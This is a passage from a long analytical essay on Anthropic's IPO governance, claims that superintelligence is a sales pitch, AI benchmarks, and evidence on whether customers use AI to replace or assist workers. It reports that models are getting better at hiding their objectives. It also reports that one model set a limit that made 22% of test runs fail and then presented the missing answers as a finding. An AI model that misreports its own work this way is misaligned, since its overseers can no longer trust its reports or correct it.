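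The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which keeps outsiders from taking over. Each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use that block, and the majority directs all of it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four people can therefore outvote all public shareholders combined on ordinary matters. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying a CNBC report, adds that the arrangement could obstruct an unwanted merger and that issuing more shares won't dilute the founders' votes. Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Once most of the founders have left and the special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups elected in different years, which also slows a takeover, as KSL's *Who controls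 powerful AI?* reports.

Suppose Anthropic held back a profitable model for a year and its share price halved. Shareholders could sell, but they could not replace the board, and a lawsuit would probably fail. Now suppose the founders wanted to release a model that the Trust considered dangerous. The Trust's directors could vote against the release, and the trustees could replace any director who wavered. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, even though it is meant to check them. Employees get special voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

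He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not much like a safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board has a safety and risk committee, but its members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Listed companies normally reserve their board nominations committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is using an exemption for controlled companies to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. These arrangements protect Anthropic from its investors far better than they protect it from its founders.

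### Selling shares in a possible catastrophe

When Anthropic offered shares to the public, it warned in its prospectus that its products could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. It discloses that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Because models have become better at concealing their objectives, Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

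Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. He justifies building it by arguing that others will do so anyway, so if Anthropic stopped, the risk would remain and the field would lose a safety-minded competitor. The Straits Times calls this the "safety through power" paradox.

The position is coherent if rivals would move just as fast without Anthropic and if Anthropic's presence makes them more careful. Both assumptions are open to question. A strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and Anthropic's success with software agents drew OpenAI towards the same customers. Someone who thinks the rivalry is the main danger will see another well-funded competitor as part of the problem, even if its intentions are good.

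Many journalists found the warnings astonishing. The Los Angeles Times columnist called the filing extraordinary and focused on Anthropic's admission that it could give no assurance that its precautions would work. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, complained instead that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the need to sell shares has already affected how Anthropic talks about its mission.

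### Who steers a company that needs this much money

Critics of this view accept that the founders were sincere but argue that capital changes an organisation anyway. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

A company can drift from its mission without anyone ordering it to change course. In 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype and had long worried about AI risk. Investors like him could not supply the sums it later needed, so it turned to Google and Amazon, whose stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the price of the share sale. Their shares carry no votes, but Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it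 uses the computing. A company with such bills will find it hard to choose research that customers won't pay for.

DeepMind's history supports the critics. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the company but never disclosed its members. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined unit now builds Google's commercial models.

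Employees' and founders' wealth also depends on the share price. Anthropic's staff could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. Dario Amodei's 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave Amodei with around $4 billion.

Amodei answered the objection on the day of the listing. He wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure". He added that the money from the sale strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so customers had covered most of its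 bills. A company with that much cash can refuse an investor's demands more easily than one that needs to raise more soon.

The founders' votes and savings matter only when the founders and their investors want different things, and so far both have wanted the most capable models that Anthropic can build. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company had raised more than SpaceX did in June. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Investors could have read that Anthropic might put its purpose ahead of their returns, but they evidently did not expect this to cost them much.

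## The view that superintelligence is mainly a sales pitch

Some of Anthropic's investors may not have taken its warnings about humanity's future literally. They could see a software company whose sales were growing very fast, and may have regarded its talk of machines that surpass human ability as the sort of thing founders say.

Many critics of the industry go further. They think talk of superhuman intelligence serves mainly to raise money, recruit staff and win political favour, and that it describes the developers' research poorly.

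A critic who calls superintelligence a sales pitch might mean that executives don't believe in the goal, that the goal has no clear meaning, or that nobody can reach it. Any one of these can be true without the others. Alchemists, for example, sincerely pursued a clear goal, turning lead into gold, but had no way to achieve it. The claims also require different evidence, since a record score in mathematics helps show what machines can do but not what Sam Altman believes.

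### What the talk buys

AI developers spend money long before they earn it. Barfield (2025) notes in *Startups and academics clash* that forecasts of human-level AI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into hardware and energy. A developer that promised only better office software would have to defend its spending against ordinary software budgets, and could hardly cite the market sizes in recent prospectuses.

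Having made the promise, a company can't easily withdraw it. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that developers' valuations may rest partly on promises of AGI, so that failure to deliver could burst a bubble. A reputation for leading the field also helps with sales and hiring. They conclude that developers have "enormous incentives" to declare some future system to be AGI. (Meta called its new unit Superintelligence Labs while recruiting from rivals in 2025, but it reportedly also offered some researchers more than $100 million, so the name can't have done all the work.)

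The word "superintelligence" gained political value in September 2026, when Donald Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and proposed using that term instead of artificial intelligence. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such language misdirects public concern and derails regulation. A government that believes it is in a race for superintelligence will probably treat the companies building it more generously than ordinary software companies.

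Even warnings of disaster can benefit the company that gives them. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its builders can keep humanity safe from it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* adds that firms promising extraordinary abilities can become indispensable advisers on their own regulation. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made the same complaint to Barfield by parodying an executive who declares the machine too dangerous for anyone else to operate and so makes everyone dependent on him.

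The research itself can look ordinary. According to *AGI is not a milestone*, the main innovation in o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, was that it had learned through reinforcement learning to search the web and use other software while it reasoned. A more competent version would be superhuman at chess because it could download and run a chess program, and it might satisfy some definitions of AGI. But building it would take only better engineering and more training, not a scientific breakthrough, and it still couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it.

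This view fairly describes much of what developers do, but it doesn't establish why they do it. A developer that wants to sell programming agents would train models to write software for longer without help, and so would one that wants AI to design its own successor.

### Whether executives believe it

Insincerity is hard to prove without private documents. ITWeb cites the tobacco industry's internal files and a fossil fuel producer whose public statements contradicted its own climate projections. No similar documents have emerged from AI developers. The private papers that have emerged, such as Musk's 2018 email about needing billions of dollars a year, show that the founders were about as ambitious in private as in public.

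Some employees clearly believe that very powerful AI is coming. Sinha recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. His resignation seems unlikely to have been part of a sales campaign, though one resignation can't establish what the executives think.

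Developers' spending is good evidence that they are confident in future revenue, but weaker evidence that they believe in superintelligence. Anthropic's purchase commitments, for example, could ruin the company if demand falls far short of its hopes. But a company that expected only enormous sales of office software might sign the same contracts, since it would need the computing power to serve its customers.

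Under securities law, exaggerating in a prospectus is riskier than exaggerating in a blog post. In the United States, people who buy newly listed shares can sue over a materially misleading statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that listed companies have for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion can be false if the company doesn't hold that opinion.

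Anthropic took some legal risk by forecasting Powerful AI in its filings, though probably not much. A plaintiff would have to show what its leaders privately believed. Courts also tend to dismiss vague ambitions as talk that no reasonable investor relies on, and an aim without a deadline is almost impossible to prove false. Altman made his boldest statements about superintelligence on blogs, not in a prospectus.

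Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, offered Barfield a simpler explanation for the gap between companies and academics, which is that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies using them. If he is right, most executives are sincere, but their agreement is weak evidence for their view, because people who already held it were more likely to join.

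Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the DAIR research institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres also treat the goal as sincere, though readers often group them with critics of hype. In their paper, they ask how AGI became a dominant goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing the paper, says they trace the values behind much of this pursuit to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited some of the eugenicists' prejudices, and that their followers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they would prefer AI systems with a well-defined scope,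 which engineers can test.

The history may be right, but an idea's origins can't show whether people should pursue it now. The movements also disagree about the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares, who come from one of them, want governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. The account doesn't obviously explain why Alibaba and DeepSeek adopted similar aims in China, either. To the extent that Gebru and Torres are right, though, people are pursuing AGI because of what they believe, so anyone who calls the goal a sales pitch can't easily cite their paper in support.

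### A goal with too many meanings

The charge of vagueness is easier to support. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complains that chief executives keep announcing the "singularity" without defining it. But his article *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* also quotes a fairly clear definition from 1965, in which the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Several developers chose looser language when they could have used Good's definition, though Anthropic's definition of Powerful AI is not far from it.

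*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case against the goal itself. Its sixteen authors, two of whom work at Google, describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same term and wrongly assume they want the same thing.

In another trap, the "goal lottery", luck or money can lead researchers to adopt a goal that has too little scientific, engineering or social merit. The name echoes the "hardware lottery", the idea that neural networks revived in the 2010s largely because suitable chips happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's definition of AGI, which emphasizes economic value, as an example of a badly supported goal. They also cite the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which persists because high scores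 bring money and reputation, even though they often predict real-world performance poorly.

The paper calls another trap "generality debt". A developer can put off deciding what a system is for by saying it will be general, but must still decide later. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, from handling many tasks to handling unfamiliar data. It also observes that AI research no longer tries to model human cognition, and that developers instead define intelligence in ways convenient for benchmarking or selling products.

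An obvious reply is to define AGI better. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a definition in 2023, with levels of AGI modelled on the levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this avoids some of the traps, and they don't think disputed concepts are bad in themselves, since arguments over what privacy and fairness mean have been useful. They object to treating AGI as a single goal for the whole field, because this pulls computing power and attention away from more specific goals. If the field must have a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is hardly more precise than AGI, and OpenAI already promises in its mission statement to benefit all of humanity.

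Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any definition could work. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could tell for certain whether it had exploded. Whether a system meets a definition based on AI's effects, such as OpenAI's, depends on the world as well as the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on people. A definition based on humanlike understanding requires knowledge of a model's internals that nobody has, and one based on test scores encourages developers to train for the tests.

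### What "normal technology" denies

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Each takes its own time, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think people should be able to keep control of AI as an ordinary tool, and that more and more human work would consist of exercising that control. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

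Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI is overrated or that its abilities are about to stop growing. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics." In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the word "normal" fits, citing another interview in which Narayanan describes AI systems that could take over most of a chief executive's big decisions.

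*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems logically right, since laws and habits can slow adoption however capable the machine is. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in *AGI is not a milestone* that they could be wrong about AI systems rapidly improving themselves, and they want early warning of it.

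Their argument therefore weakens announcements of AGI most. If no threshold separates AGI from the model before it, a company that says it has built AGI gives its customers and regulators no new reason to act. The argument leaves open whether the company could build systems that outperform people at nearly everything.

### Whether the goal is out of reach

Sceptics often cite a survey in AAAI (2025), a report that a panel of 24 researchers wrote for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which published it in March 2025. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* puts the share from North America at 53%.

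| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Would scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Which aim should have priority? | 77% chose an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, 23% the direct pursuit of AGI |
| Should AGI be publicly owned if private companies develop it? | 82% said yes |
| Should AGI research halt until full safety mechanisms exist? | 70% said no |

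The last two results come from TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. The survey is good evidence that AGI was not the main aim of most of the researchers who answered, although a developer would presumably claim to want both AGI and an acceptable balance of risks. Its evidence about feasibility is dated, because it asked about current approaches before most of the models now on sale existed. Developers have since made much of their progress with techniques applied after a model's initial training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. The respondents could therefore have been right about scaling even if AGI arrives by another route.

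Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, makes a newer argument that general intelligence is unreachable. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, he lists 23 constraints, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one cannot substitute for progress on another. One constraint is that a system's symbols have to refer to things in the world and not only to other symbols. Bakshi usefully offers five predictions that could prove him wrong. But he could be right without affecting the commercial goal, because a developer doesn't need to meet his criteria for general intelligence to sell a system that does most paid work.

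Test results from 2026 make confident claims of impossibility hard to sustain. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare developers, and 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The higher score shows what a model can do with better supporting software, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison with other developers' models. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already warned that earlier ARC tests encouraged people to chase scores, just as any other benchmark does.

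FrontierMath Tier 4 contains mathematics problems that can take specialists a long time to solve. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra reached 97.6% in September and later solved the one problem that no AI system had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected it in between after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can hardly account for most of such a large rise.

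METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this length has doubled every three to four months since 2024 for certain software tasks. But METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the leading models had by then reached about that level. The estimates also assume a 50% success rate, and a model that fails that often is a poor substitute for an employee.

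Williams reports a more striking result. In the week that Anthropic's shares began trading, one of the company's mathematicians announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others have since verified the proof. The timing was very good for Anthropic's publicity, but that does not make the proof less valid.

Bengio and colleagues, however, found in February that leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. In a study published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, an index of their essays, lists one on this evidence titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The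 "yet" is reasonable, because the agents ran on models older than Astra, and Bengio and colleagues think that progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue or accelerate dramatically.

### Progress toward what?

Developers have best answered the charge that superhuman performance is out of reach, since it is plainly possible in some demanding fields. Critics lack evidence that developers are insincere, but the goal of superintelligence is still vague enough to include almost anything that sells.

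Suppose OpenAI's invoice-processing model learns to handle insurance claims. OpenAI could count this as progress toward AGI because the model can now do slightly more economically valuable work. If Meta's glasses keep track of where their owner left the keys, Meta could call that a step toward personal superintelligence. Developers can thus pursue their own aims under a shared label while outsiders assume it means something else, a freedom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "conceptual arbitrage."

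Setting a date makes a goal only slightly easier to check. Altman and Pachocki gave March 2028 for their automated researcher, but nobody will be able to say that they missed that date without knowing how large a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research the system has to do.

When OpenAI introduced Sora in 2024, it called the ability to simulate the real world an important milestone on the way to AGI. It has since dropped Sora but still says it is on its way to AGI. It may have learned that video would not lead there, or it may have needed the computing power for customers who paid more, and either reason would be consistent with the goal.

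## Do customers pay for replacement or for help?

It is easier to check what customers buy than what executives believe. A developer that earned most of its revenue from tasks customers hand over whole would have a strong reason to build systems that need no human, while one that earned it from people who work alongside a model could do well by building better tools. Current sales can't show whether the Mechanize founders' prediction about the long run is right, but they help pay for current research, and a developer that listens to its customers gets its feedback from current ones.

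### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed evidence in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February. It matched them to tasks on O*NET, the US government's list of what people in each occupation do, and sorted them into five types by how the user and Claude worked together.

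Anthropic counts two of the types as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user hands over the task and then asks for changes, for example by telling Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The other three count as augmentation. In task iteration, the user and Claude refine a piece of work together. In learning, the user asks for an explanation, and in validation, the user asks Claude to check something. A feedback loop is hard to distinguish from task iteration, and two sensible people could classify the same exchange about an email differently.

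| Data from | Claude.ai, augmentation | Claude.ai, automation | Metered access, automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not yet studied |
| August 2025 | about 47% | about 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | Still the larger share |

The Claude.ai columns come from the January 2026 edition, where Anthropic (2026) reported the November shares and the change since August. Claude.ai is the chatbot that individuals use. With metered access (the API), customers pay by the token to send requests to Claude from their own software, and Anthropic says businesses make up most of that traffic. The 77% comes from an earlier edition, where Anthropic compared it with about 50% on Claude.ai.

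The share of directive conversations on Claude.ai, in which people hand over whole tasks, rose from 27% to 39% in the seven months to August 2025, then fell to 32% by November. Anthropic concluded that the long-run trend was still towards automation, because the November share was higher than January's, but that the August figure had made it look faster than it was. In February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again.

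Automation in the metered traffic fell sharply between November and February. Part of the drop may reflect a change in what Anthropic was counting rather than a retreat by business customers. Claude Code had come to supply a large share of the sampled traffic, and it breaks a programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. Programmers were also moving their work from the chatbot to more automated tools like Claude Code, which would make the chatbot's remaining traffic look more collaborative even if the remaining users had not changed how they worked.

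In June 2026, Anthropic rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chatbot and Cowork. About two thirds of that gap came from people leaving more to Claude's judgment on the same kinds of work. A typical user who wanted a blog post went through 13 rounds of messages in the chatbot or Cowork, but gave Claude Code a single instruction. The product seems to influence how much people delegate, so a developer can change what its customers want by changing the product.

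### What a delegated conversation leaves out

Suppose an insurer's software sends every new claim to Claude for a one-page summary, which an adjuster reads before deciding what to pay. The exchange counts as automation because the log contains an instruction and an answer, but the adjuster still has a job and may do it better. Now suppose an editor spends an hour polishing an article with Claude, which counts as augmentation. If the editor now finishes three articles in the time one used to take, the publisher may decide it needs fewer editors.

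Anthropic's classifier uses data from the conversation, not from what the employer does afterwards. The sample also leaves out businesses that use Claude through other companies' clouds, such as Amazon's, and their usage may differ from that of customers who buy directly from Anthropic.

Users don't seem to equate delegating work to AI with being replaced by it. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular users in the spring of 2026 and linked their answers to how they used Claude. Those who delegated most expected AI to take on more of their work within a year, but they were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents had chosen both to use Claude and to answer the survey, and nearly a third worked in computing or mathematics, so they probably had better prospects than most people. Over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance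 of losing their job within a year.

Experience also seems to lead people to collaborate more with Claude. In the February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to refine work with Claude and much less likely to delegate it. Anthropic had guessed the opposite a year before. These users also got successful results about five percentage points more often, though people whom Claude disappointed had presumably stopped using it and so weren't in the comparison.

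Anthropic uses Claude to sort the conversations into types and to judge whether each one succeeded. The company also makes the product, defines the categories and chooses what to publish. It has the same reasons to avoid talk of replacement here as in its prospectus, though it did publish the 77% figure, shares the data behind its reports and has let three outside research groups design studies of its usage data. The classifier still needs an independent check, especially when the headline shares move by only four or five points between editions.

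### From conversations to revenue

A task's share of conversations can differ from its share of revenue. Anthropic found in June that building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while an explanation used about a fifth as many. At the same price per token, one app would bring in about as much revenue as fifteen explanations. The kinds of output in which users left more to Claude also tended to use more tokens.

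In the November split on Claude.ai, 45 of every 100 conversations were automated and 52 were collaborative. If an automated conversation used three times as many tokens as a collaborative one, a ratio chosen purely for illustration, the automated conversations would use 135 units and the collaborative ones 52. Automation would then account for 72% of the tokens, although people collaborate in most conversations.

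However, Anthropic also found that users were more involved in higher-wage work, which it takes as a sign of augmentation. It divided work conversations into three groups by the wages of the occupation that normally does the task. A typical conversation in the top group used about twice as many tokens as one in the bottom group, partly because Claude wrote more in each turn and partly because users took about 1.5 times as many turns. But all of these token counts come from the chatbot and Cowork, where many customers pay a flat monthly fee and extra tokens are mainly a cost to Anthropic. Metered business traffic, which matters most for revenue, could show a quite different pattern.

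### What happens when a buyer hands over a whole project

The Remote Labor Index tests replacement fairly directly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built it from 240 projects that people had already been paid to do, most of them bought from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the work and the product a professional delivered (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Half took a person longer than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

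Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an AI agent the same brief and files as a human professional. Three human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The paper reports that the evaluators agree about 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

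When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects in 240. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also gave the agents a full desktop computer with more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the first one's drafts. They also raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5.

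A client could try the model first and hire a freelancer only if it failed. If the model does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, it has a 15.8% chance of saving the client $633, so trying it first is worthwhile only if the attempt and the inspection together cost less than about $100. Fable 5's spending limit alone was higher than that, though some attempts must have cost less. Clients could improve the odds by choosing work that suits the model. Early successes clustered in audio editing, logos, advertisements and written reports, so a business that buys hundreds of logos a year might already profit from automation.

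Having another model inspect the work is unlikely to make inspection much cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. A buyer who trusted that judge would pay for a lot of work that a person would reject. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the crude 3D model it supplied with the picture did not match. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover the mismatch.

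Even a high score would not show that AI can replace an employee. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index and two similar tests, including OpenAI's GDPval, and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained to represent whole jobs. The index also leaves out work that requires dealing with clients, such as tutoring and customer service. This could make AI look less capable than it is in the market, because customer service is one of the kinds of work businesses most readily automate.

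Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) later tried newer models on their own work at Epoch AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work they produced in the evaluation. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the test runs could not return an answer, and presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So Epoch gets help with most of its work and has handed over a small part of it, which is probably a common position for a customer in 2026.

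### What clients do in the freelance market

Freelancers are much easier to replace than employees, so substitution by AI ought to show up early on Upwork. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings also became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. Clients seem to have replaced some freelancers and become less willing to pay extra for the expertise of those they still hired.

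OpenAI and Upwork's findings are more encouraging. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026) reports larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) notes that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than for similar work without AI, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Clients were buying more work at nearly the same price per hour. OpenAI and Upwork did not claim that AI caused the difference, and both companies profit if people believe that AI and freelancers go well together.

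Upwork (2026) reported in July that the number of contracts for creative work with generative AI grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. For professional services in which experts add AI to an established field, contracts grew by 72% and earnings rose by 22%. Some customers on the marketplace thus want cheap output, while others pay more for an expert with better tools. A developer can sell to both groups, and its model may do similar things for each.

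### What large customers report

In twelve months, the number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more annually grew from under 1,000 to almost 12,000, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The amount a customer spends doesn't show whether it is paying for replacement or for help. A company that spends $2 million a year might be using AI in place of twenty employees who cost $100,000 each, or giving 5,000 employees an assistant at $400 each.

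Anthropic's prospectus includes case studies of customers, which Cabot Wealth (2026), an investment newsletter, went through with some scepticism.

| Customer | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Bristol-Myers Squibb, drugs | A type of research question takes five minutes to answer instead of two months |
| Salesforce, software | "Effective output" per developer up 151% in a year |
| Legora, software for lawyers | 4.3 non-billable hours saved per lawyer each week |
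| International Rescue Committee, aid | 464 staff hours saved a week among 300 users, or about 1.5 hours each |
| PayPal, payments | 45 minutes saved per sales employee each week |

Most of these customers measure the benefit per employee, which makes sense only if they kept those employees. This fits the view that businesses pay for help rather than replacement. But Anthropic chose the examples, and it was unlikely to choose a customer that had just laid off much of its staff.

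Cabot Wealth considers the results outside software and drug research paltry, but the tools may still be worth buying. If a PayPal sales employee costs $50 an hour (an invented figure), saving 45 minutes a week is worth nearly $2,000 a year. Cabot Wealth also reports that the consulting firm Accenture has capped its spending on Claude at $29 per employee a month, or $348 a year, unless the employee charges the extra to a particular budget. At that price, the same time saving would pay for the tool several times over. The cap is also a tiny fraction of a salary, so Accenture evidently doesn't value general access to Claude the way it would value another consultant.

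Larger surveys show companies adopting AI faster than they profit from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who advises Upwork, said that most of the nearly 6,000 executives he and his colleagues surveyed had seen little measurable impact. A company that replaced a department with software would notice the saved wages, but if AI saves each of 10,000 employees a few minutes, they can easily spend the time on longer lunches or more careful emails. These results therefore fit help somewhat better than replacement, though they would also fit failed attempts at replacement, or savings that were spent on paying the AI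 developer.

Programming is the most common use of Claude, and there too the gains are smaller by the time they reach customers. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Salesforce's 151% may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of how much more software its customers received. An AI developer paid by the token earns money from coding activity whether or not it leads to a finished product, at least until customers start to ask what they got for their money.

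### Young workers and the jobs that never open

Erik Brynjolfsson, who warned about this kind of substitution in his work on the Turing Trap, has studied employment with his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Their first paper, in 2025, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment had fallen among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs. The decline among young workers appeared only in occupations where, according to Anthropic's Index, people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and not in those where they mainly use it to augment their work. In the economists' August 2026 update, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

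The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so its authors don't claim that AI is eliminating office jobs on a large scale. Other economists question how much AI contributed even to the young workers' losses. Technology companies cut back hiring after interest rates rose in 2022, before most of them had a use for chatbots. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they left out technology companies and when they compared occupations within the same firm. That makes interest rates a less likely explanation, though a company may still cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

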